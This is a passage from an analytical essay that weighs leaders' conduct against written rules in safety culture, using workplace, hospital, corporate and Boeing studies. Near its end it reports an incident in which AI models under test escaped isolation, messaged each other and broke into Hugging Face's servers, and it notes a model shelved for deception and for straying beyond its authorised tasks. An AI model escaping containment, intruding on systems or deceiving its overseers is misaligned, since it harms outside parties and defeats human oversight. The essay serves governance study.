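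Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a longer programme in many more hospitals. They drew 92 American hospitals at random for a safety survey, then randomly chose 24 to run the programme for 18 months from January 2005. Chief executives, chief nurses and other senior managers watched staff at work for 30 minutes to two hours and held open meetings about safety. They then met the unit's manager to decide which problems to fix and who would fix them. The final analysis compared 56 work areas that took part with 138 in control hospitals.

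Tucker and Singer measured how strongly nurses agreed, on a five-point scale, that quality and safety were getting better. After adjusting for each hospital's size, the area's starting score and other factors, they found that the programme lowered this score by 0.17 points. Without adjustment, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the visited areas and stayed at 3.8 in the others. The harm was therefore small, and its size depends on the adjustment. Four of the 24 chosen hospitals and 20 of the 68 control hospitals dropped out. The hospitals refused to share their figures on safety incidents, so nobody knows whether the programme affected patients. Still, the programme was expensive and took up senior managers' time, and on average nurses saw no benefit from it.

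Tucker and Singer suspect that managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. In one emergency department, staff reported long waits for laboratory results. The researchers watched the manager spend a whole safety meeting having staff rank their problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0. In another, a safety committee had to validate problems before anyone could work on them, and the score fell from 4.3 to 2.0. That hospital's safety officer explained that people become more aware of problems, and when nothing happens "it becomes a bone of contention". In a third, managers used the visits partly to record staff's own failings, such as not washing their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff".

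A more successful surgical ward had a medication room too small for two nurses to use at once. The chief operating officer noticed this only after watching the nurses at work, and the ward moved the room to a larger space. The ward's score rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

These cases illustrate the explanation vividly, but they are the most extreme ones. Only about five nurses per work area answered each survey, so one or two new respondents could change an area's score substantially, and very high initial scores were likely to fall anyway.

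The statistics identify two things that went with better results:

- In the 24 areas that rated their problems, scores improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning that staff could fix them within 30 days. A share 27 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with about 0.27 points more improvement.
- Across all the visited areas, scores improved more where a senior manager took personal responsibility for a larger share of the problems. A share 23 points higher went with about 0.18 points more improvement.

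Tucker and Singer report much larger effects in their text, 1.0 and 0.79 points, but those figures match their tables only if they describe going from none of the problems to all of them. Areas that solved more of their most serious problems did no better. The hospitals chose their own approaches, so easy fixes and executive ownership may just be signs of a well-run ward.

The share of problems that an area acted on, 62% on average, had almost no correlation with the change in its score (0.08). This counts against the idea that unanswered questions alone did the damage, because areas that answered more of them should then have done better. Nurses may care more about whether they see a quick result, and whether someone powerful is responsible for it, than about the total number of actions. Talking about hazards may also make people notice more of them, so that ratings fall even when conditions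 have not got worse.

Bayes' rule shows why asking a question could still raise the stakes for a leader. If a fault stays unfixed and no leader has asked about it, even leaders who put safety first might not know of it. Their inaction is then weak evidence, like the dismissal of a probable false alarm, and might lower staff's confidence in them only from 50% to 46%. Once a leader has asked and heard about the fault, ignorance can no longer explain inaction. Doing nothing then lowers confidence to 25%, as the dismissed alert did in the earlier calculation, while a repair raises it to 88%.

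Under the same invented rates, 70% of safety-first leaders and 10% of the others act, so leaders would repair the fault in 40% of cases. Average confidence after asking would be 0.4 × 88% + 0.6 × 25%, or 50%, the same as before. Asking lowers trust on average only if leaders act less often than staff expected. An executive who promises to listen raises that expectation, so the same amount of action looks worse. In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer similarly advised hospitals that would not commit fully to the visits to do something else.

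Earlier enthusiasm for these visits may have come partly from hospitals that were good at them. Tucker and Singer describe seven hospitals that started a similar programme. Only two kept it going for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, and there were no published results for the other five.

### One-to-one meetings at Sandoz

The largest experiment involved office and research staff, who resemble an AI company's staff more than welders or nurses do. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports this trial, conducted with Sandoz, then a division of the drug company Novartis. The trial covered about 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees in more than 65 countries between September and November 2021.

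They randomly divided the teams into three groups. The company's leadership emailed managers in two of the groups, asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member for six weeks. These managers also received two reminders and a page of guidance. In one group, the guidance was to ask about the person's needs and aspirations, such as career plans or work-life balance. In the other, it was to ask what was getting in the way of the person's work and to help remove it. Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

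Managers who received the emails held more meetings, especially if they got the page about personal needs. Psychological safety in their teams rose by 1.82 points, or 2.2% of the starting average. The page about obstacles had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The figures include managers who ignored the emails, so the effect of holding the meetings was probably larger. Teams that had felt least safe gained most from the conversations about needs, and employees also felt more supported by their manager.

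Employees felt more able to speak their minds within their team, but not in the wider organisation. This is probably the trial's most important result for AI oversight, because a warning about a launch usually has to go beyond the team. The researchers also only surveyed employees about their feelings soon after the six weeks, and did not measure whether anybody raised a difficult problem.

Castro and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025, and its summary now describes over 500 teams and more than 4,300 employees. The main finding is still that conversations about personal needs increased psychological safety. Conversations about tasks helped only teams that already had a moderate level of it. The effects were strongest in majority-male teams and under junior leaders.

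The emails and guidance were themselves documents, though nobody enforced them. A single page from headquarters changed what some managers did, and employees then responded to those managers.

### Which leaders and which conduct

The successful programmes mostly changed the leaders closest to the work.

| Experiment | Leaders who changed | Comparison | Evidence besides staff's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
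| Zohar, metal plant | Supervisors | 18 groups | Minor injuries fell |
| Zohar and Luria, three plants | Supervisors | None | Unsafe acts fell |
| Zohar and Polachek, heavy manufacturing | Supervisors | 13 teams, random | Audit scores rose |
| Kines and colleagues, construction | Foremen | 3 foremen | Site conditions improved |
| Thomas and colleagues, one hospital | Vice presidents | 12 units, random | None |
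| Tucker and Singer, many hospitals | Chief executives and other senior managers | 138 work areas, random | None |
| Castro and colleagues, drug company | Team managers | About 330 teams, random | None |

Senior leaders' conduct may still matter. Supervisors talked to their workers every day for months, while the Houston executives came three times. Supervisors also received figures on how they were behaving and tried to improve them, whereas executives received a list of questions to ask. Nobody has given chief executives regular feedback on what their staff hear from them and compared the results with a control group. Zohar and Polachek expected changes in senior managers' messages to reach lower levels, but they didn't test this.

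The best evidence for supervisors also depends heavily on one researcher. Zohar took part in all four favourable safety studies in the table, including the Danish one. The results may still be correct, but teams that develop a method often get better results from it than others do later.

All these workplaces already had safety rules. The company Zohar and Polachek studied introduced the project to supervisors as a way to close the gap between its formal policy and practice on the shop floor. The experiments therefore show how much leaders can add by improving their conduct when a policy exists, but not what the same change would achieve without one. This makes them compatible with both the view that leaders' conduct matters more than documents and the view that the two depend on each other. They do count against a strong form of the case for written rules, in which supervisors' behaviour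 makes little difference once the rules are in place.

### From factories to AI companies

Careful work brings even less natural feedback in AI than it did in factories, where supervisors' attention solved the problem. An engineer who spends two days investigating an alert will usually find nothing wrong, and any harm from ignoring one may appear months later, among users the engineer never meets. A manager's reaction may be almost the only reward for careful checking, so managers' conduct could have more influence than it did on the factory floor.

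But the manager has less to react to than a foreman who can see a missing guard rail. A closed alert looks the same whether the engineer investigated it for two days or two minutes, so praise for closing alerts could encourage people to close them faster. To reward real checking, the manager would have to read some of the investigations, which takes technical skill and time that the manager may not have during a busy launch week.

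Tucker and Singer's advice to begin with easy problems also has to be applied with care. They suggest it may apply to software companies, where many small faults contribute to failures and no single one dominates. That may be true of a slow testing tool or a confusing dashboard, and fixing those would show engineers that speaking up gets results. It is less likely to be true of dangerous abilities in a new model, where one unresolved alert could matter more than a hundred minor faults. If a company fixed the dashboard but released the model without resolving the alert, its staff surveys might still improve.

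The feedback method would transfer more easily because it does not depend on counting accidents. Each week, someone outside the team could ask a few engineers what their manager last talked to them about, then show the manager the results. In Zohar and Polachek's study, each worker's interview took three to five minutes. The executive who runs the launch meeting could receive the same feedback as the team managers.

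## What happens when the written rules change

The experiments on supervisors changed how leaders behaved and kept the rules the same. Studies of written rules try to do the opposite, but new rules usually come with other changes, such as training, publicity or inspections. How strongly rules are enforced also varies widely. Hardly anyone checks whether programmers follow their profession's code of ethics, whereas hospitals expect surgeons to complete a checklist and safety inspectors can fine factories.

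### A code of ethics for programmers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to guide the decisions of people who build software. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM code, and they read a short version of the code and received a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short dilemmas, seven based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, they chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure.

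The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students had looked at the code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study would probably have missed a difference of 15 percentage points on any one dilemma. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, for example, 74% of the participants who saw the code chose the same option, compared with 62% of the others (students and professionals combined). Chance could easily produce one such gap among 11 dilemmas, but a real effect of that size would be useful. The comparison group had also heard that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to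 that statement. Participants also only said what they would do, without pressure from a deadline or a boss.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers at Volkswagen had objected to managers but had not gone to the authorities. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 were willing. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. An AI company could easily test whether such stories have an effect by telling a random half of its new engineers about a real failure before they read the release policy.

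### Having a code and enforcing it

Earlier studies of codes had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no effect. One possible reason is that some companies enforce their codes and others do not. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) covering more than 30 years of research found no detectable effect of merely having a code, but fewer unethical choices where companies enforced one strongly. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the conclusion about enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. It also argues that conscientious people are "more responsive to code enforcement", which would mean that enforcement does more than deter would-be cheats. But another meta-analysis, on preventing corporate crime, found that codes had a significant benefit, as did enforcement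 and support from top management.

Researchers often measure enforcement by asking employees whether their company punishes people who break the code. The answers depend on what employees have seen managers do, so evidence that enforcement works is partly evidence about how managers behave. If an AI company's policy forbids shipping with an open alert, but the company promoted the executive who did so last spring, its engineers would report that the policy isn't enforced.

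### Values on the company website

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) examined the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, advertised on their websites in 2011. About 85% had a section on the company's values, and 70% claimed integrity or something close to it, such as honesty or accountability. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the others, no more valuable relative to their assets, and no less likely to face class-action lawsuits. They did have more satisfied customers, perhaps because customers are the intended readers. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that the values companies advertised were uncorrelated with the values their employees, and even their managers, shared.

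Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. The economists obtained survey data from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, covering 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees. Employees rated statements including "Management's actions match its words." Among the listed companies, a score one standard deviation higher on this statement was associated with a ratio of market value to assets about 0.19 standard deviations higher.

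That figure depends heavily on how the economists corrected for a halo effect. Contented employees tend to agree with every favourable statement in a survey, so the economists adjusted for answers to a statement that should have had nothing to do with integrity. They got 0.19 when they used "This is a physically safe place to work" and 0.47 when they used "I can be myself around here". For the number of job applicants per vacancy, the choice of statement reversed the direction of the result.

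Physical safety is an odd choice for the unrelated statement. According to Zohar's theory of safety climate, whether managers do what they say is one of the main things that makes a workplace safe. If so, adjusting for safety removes part of the influence of honest managers, and 0.19 is too low. But success may also make it easier for managers to keep their promises, such as a promise not to lay people off. The companies had also applied to appear on a list of good employers, so they are an unusual group.

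The economists also compared integrity with formal features of corporate governance. Neither the share of company insiders on the board nor a standard index of shareholders' rights was clearly linked to integrity. Lawyers and investors designed these arrangements to protect shareholders, so the result is weak evidence about rules written for safety. It does suggest that a company may be well governed in the financial sense and still have managers whom staff don't believe. Companies listed on a stock exchange scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, though firms that choose to list may already have differed from those that stay private.

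All this is about business performance, and an AI developer could do very well commercially while neglecting oversight.

### The surgical checklist

A checklist has more force than a statement of values because it tells particular people to do particular things at a particular moment. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for example, who the patient is, that they have given antibiotics and that no sponge is missing. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

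Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly, and in July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

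| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Day surgery, before the checklist | 10% of patients | 61% of patients |
| Main push behind the checklist | A local project leader, management support and visits from the researchers | Public reporting of each hospital's compliance |

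Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. A separate study of children's operations in the province found no improvement in complications either. Researchers have offered several explanations besides the obvious one, that a procedure works when people want it and fails when a government imposes it. These explanations have different implications for an AI company.

### Did Ontario's surgeons use it?

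Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, thought hospitals had probably not used the checklist properly. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes him as writing that "gaming is universal" and that whoever handles the documentation will make sure every box is ticked.

The compliance figures do look suspicious. From the summer of 2010, Ontario's hospitals together always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. A hospital staff member, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether each operation counted as compliant. By contrast, in a Dutch hospital that had also made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in 39% of operations.

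Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell sharply among patients whose checklist was complete, but not among the others. That seems to support Leape, but Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of it, because staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies. Suppose, as an invented example, that the checklist has no effect and a hospital operates on 800 planned patients, of whom 0.5% die, and 200 emergency patients, of whom 5% die. The overall death rate is 1.4%. If staff complete the checklist for 90% of planned patients and 20% of emergency ones, the death rate among patients with a complete checklist is only 0.7%, so the checklist would appear to have halved deaths.

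An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing launches that had a complete release checklist with launches that didn't. Teams will probably skip steps when they are in a hurry, and hurried launches may go badly for reasons other than the skipped steps.

Managers can get staff to fill in forms. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that at a hospital in Split, Croatia, the share of the checklist that staff completed rose from 78.3% to 94.7% after a letter from the director, meetings with heads of department and an audit. The hospital measured how complete the forms were, which is the measure Leape distrusts. Someone has to watch a surgical team, or a launch team, to learn whether it pauses to discuss its doubts.

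### Did they lack support?

Leape's other explanation, given in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), is that Ontario told hospitals to adopt the checklist without giving them the help they needed. He describes the real aim as making everyone in the operating room feel personally responsible for safety. This is hard where everyone treats the surgeon as captain of the ship. He points to the infection programme in Michigan, where chief executives had to commit in writing before their hospitals could join.

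The eight hospitals had a good deal of help. Each had a researcher on site to lead the project, and the programme accepted only hospitals whose administration supported it. Before introducing the checklist, the organisers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. Results from individual hospitals also suggest that the listed steps explain only part of the improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the steps. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could account for this, since the checklist also required introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure. Staff may also have worked differently because they knew they were being studied.

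But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, although nobody required formal team training and some of these programmes may have been minimal. Hospitals that adopted the checklist before the main rush, which were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it later.

### Was the checklist oversold?

The Ontario researchers answered their critics in a second article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They found it telling that few experts had considered that the checklist might not work very well. They argued that its items combined could not be expected to halve deaths, and that North American hospitals had required many of those items for years. They also argued that simple before-and-after comparisons tend to exaggerate benefits, particularly if a study counts only patients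 with a complete checklist.

That last point doesn't apply to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled patients in sequence whether or not staff completed the checklist. The Ontario study also compared results before and after the checklist, but surgery tends to get safer over time, so any such trend should have made Ontario's checklist look better than it was.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped create the checklist, objected that Ontario's study covered too few operations, that they were not complex enough, and that three months was too short a time. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports these criticisms, and readers can check each one against the published figures.

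- The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, but not a smaller benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A 20% reduction would mean about 150 fewer deaths in Ontario every three months, which no health minister would call a failure.
- Much of Ontario's surgery was indeed minor, and a fifth of it was on eyes. But among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, also not a significant change, so low risk can't be the whole explanation.
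- The researchers began counting three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, and longer periods gave similar results. The eight-hospital study began collecting data in the first week of use and found a large effect, so it is difficult to argue that benefits take longer to appear.

Later evidence is more favourable to the checklist. In a Norwegian trial, surgical units adopted it in random order and had fewer complications when using it. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a national programme in Scotland during which deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, though Scottish hospitals made other safety improvements in the same years. The most plausible reading is that the checklist has a real but modest benefit, that it helps less where its steps are already routine, and that publishing compliance figures did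 little to make teams use it well.

For AI developers, the Ontario experience is mainly a reason not to treat completion rates as evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence about whether a release checklist is worth having. But as the comparison with Michigan showed, AI companies have neither a proven list of steps nor quick results, so an empty routine could last for years before anybody noticed.

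### Risk officers and inspectors

Banks offer evidence on a stronger kind of document, one that gives somebody authority. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk departments at large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among its best-paid people, and if its board's risk committee was active. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

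Cautious banks may choose to have strong risk departments, so the structure may be a result of caution rather than its cause. The index also includes the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Pay is a good test of whether a title carries authority, but it is also one way leaders show what they value. If an AI company appointed a chief risk officer but paid them a third of what the head of product earned, it would have the structure on paper, but its engineers would know that the head of product's opinion counted for more.

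The cleanest evidence on enforcement comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no detectable harm to employment, sales or the companies' survival.

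Both groups had to obey the same safety law throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of inspections when the written rules stay the same. It doesn't show which part of the visit mattered. Inspectors can impose penalties, but they also point out hazards that a manager missed, and a visit may give a worried safety officer a better argument for spending money.

Careless handling of an AI alert is harder to spot than a missing machine guard, so the 9.4% reduction isn't a reliable forecast of what inspections of AI companies would achieve.

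### Boeing's safety procedures

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed more than 250 people, and reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in February 2024.

The panel largely accepted the content of Boeing's safety management procedures, which followed international and American frameworks. But Boeing had not organised them to ensure that all employees understood their own part, and the procedures and training confused people because they were complex and kept changing. The panel also described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose members approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf to protect them from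 pressure. The panel thought this had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

Events supported both concerns. In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had opened it during repairs and closed it without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing's written process for removing parts required a record of the work, but nobody made one. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the process consistently. Later that year the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million, alleging, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the approval unit to sign off an aircraft that did not meet standards, so that the company could keep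 to its delivery schedule.

The FAA also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Each aircraft sells for tens of millions of dollars, so the limit gave Boeing a far stronger reason to improve than the proposed fines did. A regulator that could stop an AI company from releasing its next model until the company's alert process worked would have similar leverage.

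Boeing is a single case, and investigators examined it because things had gone wrong. Still, it shows two different problems that an AI company could easily confuse. The workers who left no record may not have known the process well enough, and clearer documents and training can help with that. The employee who allegedly pressed for a signature was dealing with someone who had already made the right judgement, so a better manual would not have helped.

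### The force behind a document

Across these studies, results were better where written standards were more strongly enforced. Researchers found little or no effect from codes and advertised values, an uncertain effect from a checklist that depended on how hospitals used it, and a clear effect from inspections. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes, including students' intentions, surgical deaths and factory injuries. But the inspection study, which involved the strongest enforcement, was also the best designed to show cause, so the pattern is unlikely to be due only to weak methods in that study.

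This evidence favours enforcement more than documents. It casts doubt on the hope that publishing a rule, and perhaps having people tick boxes against it, will be enough. Documents still matter, because an inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and the member of Boeing's approval unit needed one in order to refuse. None of these studies tested enforcement without a written rule.

The evidence also supports written governance over leaders' conduct less strongly than it might appear, because leaders do most of the enforcing inside a company. They decide whether to punish a breach, what to pay the risk officer and whether anyone verifies completed checklists. Only an outside body, such as California's safety agency, can enforce rules without depending on the goodwill of the people they constrain. Even its inspectors leave after a visit, so staff will be dealing with their own managers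 the next time an alert interrupts a launch.

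## What the record of frontier AI developers shows

The public record on frontier AI companies consists of announcements, safety policies, resignation statements, news reports and one detailed account of an incident. Most of it concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, partly because many of its safety staff have left and some have explained why. No published experiment has varied leaders' conduct or written rules inside a frontier AI company.

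### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The company publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power. The law and national security publication Lawfare considers this a substantial commitment, because computing power is OpenAI's main expense. The pledge put leaders' plans for allocating resources in writing, so staff could compare those plans with what leaders did.

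Jan Leike, one of the team's two heads, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint. Leike also wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

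The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Superalignment team received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to people who had worked on the team or closely with it. It is unclear whether this broke OpenAI's pledge, which was vaguer than most accounts of it. In July 2023, OpenAI offered the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. If this meant a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had at the time, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more, falling to 2% once capacity had grown tenfold. Capacity is unlikely to have grown that much in the ten months before Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, left, so this reading doesn't explain the reported figure. But the pledge could also have allowed OpenAI to give the team very little at first and make up the difference by 2027, in which case OpenAI had not yet broken it when it closed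 the team.

OpenAI didn't promise a particular number of chips by a particular date, so Leike couldn't show whether it had kept its pledge. The pledge still helped him because it included a published figure. Research teams nearly always want more computing power, and without that figure his complaint would have sounded like an ordinary budget dispute. The episode doesn't establish Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, since leaders might take the risk seriously and still doubt that this team was the best way to reduce it.

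A month later, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked for better whistleblower protection. The request suggests that these employees, who doubted their leaders' conduct, thought written rules could protect them from it.

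### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published the next month, is probably the most detailed public account of how staff at a frontier developer handled a series of alerts.

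The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Staff had several opportunities to notice that the isolation was failing.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission | No response on record |
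| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security test and to the exchange of messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The service had failed, and responders found an intruder with administrator-level control | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages | Security tests resumed |
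| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's models were involved | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, within a week of the tests restarting.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May", though it would be more precise to say that one team knew. OpenAI writes that in early July the messages and their significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either those leaders had not heard what the internal team saw in May and what responders found in June, or they had not recognized its significance.

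The decision on 27 June resembles the one at NASA. The on-call staff seem to have considered whether they needed to stop the test rather than whether it was safe to continue. They had also found where the alert came from, which can make an alert feel resolved even when its cause is the problem. But OpenAI's account doesn't cover what managers had said about interrupting tests. The staff may have expected a bad reaction if they stopped the run, or thought the run was harmless. Commercial pressure is a less obvious explanation than it would be in a launch week, because a company can usually restart a test at modest cost.

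OpenAI has since changed its rules. Monitoring software now reads the models' written reasoning during more of the company's research, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which reverses the burden of proof. Under this rule, the responders to the 27 June alert would have had to pause the test, because they had established that the alert was real. The company is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause, and it is working on tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers a page. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

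These changes are a strong point in favour of written governance, since OpenAI found that part of the problem was that nobody had defined when to escalate or who could decide. But the new rule will also test leaders' conduct. Suppose staff have to pause five experiments a month because they cannot clear an alert in half an hour, and one such pause in 50 prevents a serious incident. On average, they would prevent one incident every ten months and interrupt their colleagues' work 49 times for nothing. If managers complain about those 49 pauses, staff will learn to dismiss alerts as false before the half hour is up, so that they don't have to pause the experiment.

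Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI says "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That claim is hard to assess without knowing how many similar alerts its staff were handling at the time. Ignoring one of three alerts that month would be careless, but ignoring one of 300 would be easier to understand. OpenAI also had reason to choose its words carefully, because fifteen states had told it to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had just subpoenaed it. Its report focuses on technical lessons, while a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents continues.

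The incident also exposed a gap in written governance. Release checklists apply to launches, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents is similarly limited to models that a company has placed on the market.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (15 September 2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Chief executives often make such statements, so this one would have given staff little reason to change their minds about the company.

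Two weeks later, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

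This is the clearest recent case of a frontier developer giving up a planned launch because a model missed the company's standards. It fits the argument for documents well, since the company had a standard to test the model against and acted on the result. It fits the argument for conduct equally well. Executives applied the standard without being forced to by anyone outside the company, and they accepted an expensive delay. Staff learn most about a company's priorities from decisions of this kind.

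How much staff should have learned from the decision to shelve the model depends on the circumstances. The earlier calculation assumed that few other leaders would delay, so one delay raised an engineer's confidence that the leader puts safety first from 50% to 88%. After the Hugging Face incident, with several states investigating, a leader who cared only about the company's reputation might have shelved the model too. If 90% of safety-first leaders and 50% of the others would have shelved it, the engineer's confidence rises only to 64%.

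OpenAI had also been raising its alignment standards since the summer. The company says the stricter requirements are slowing releases. The written standard, the leaders' caution and outside pressure all increased within about three months. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed the standards in force a year earlier, or whether executives would have enforced the new ones if the summer had been uneventful.

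### Three dismissals

Days later, on 1 October, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

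*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their accounts. Korbak says the company told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by monitors. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

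OpenAI rejects this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini's magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

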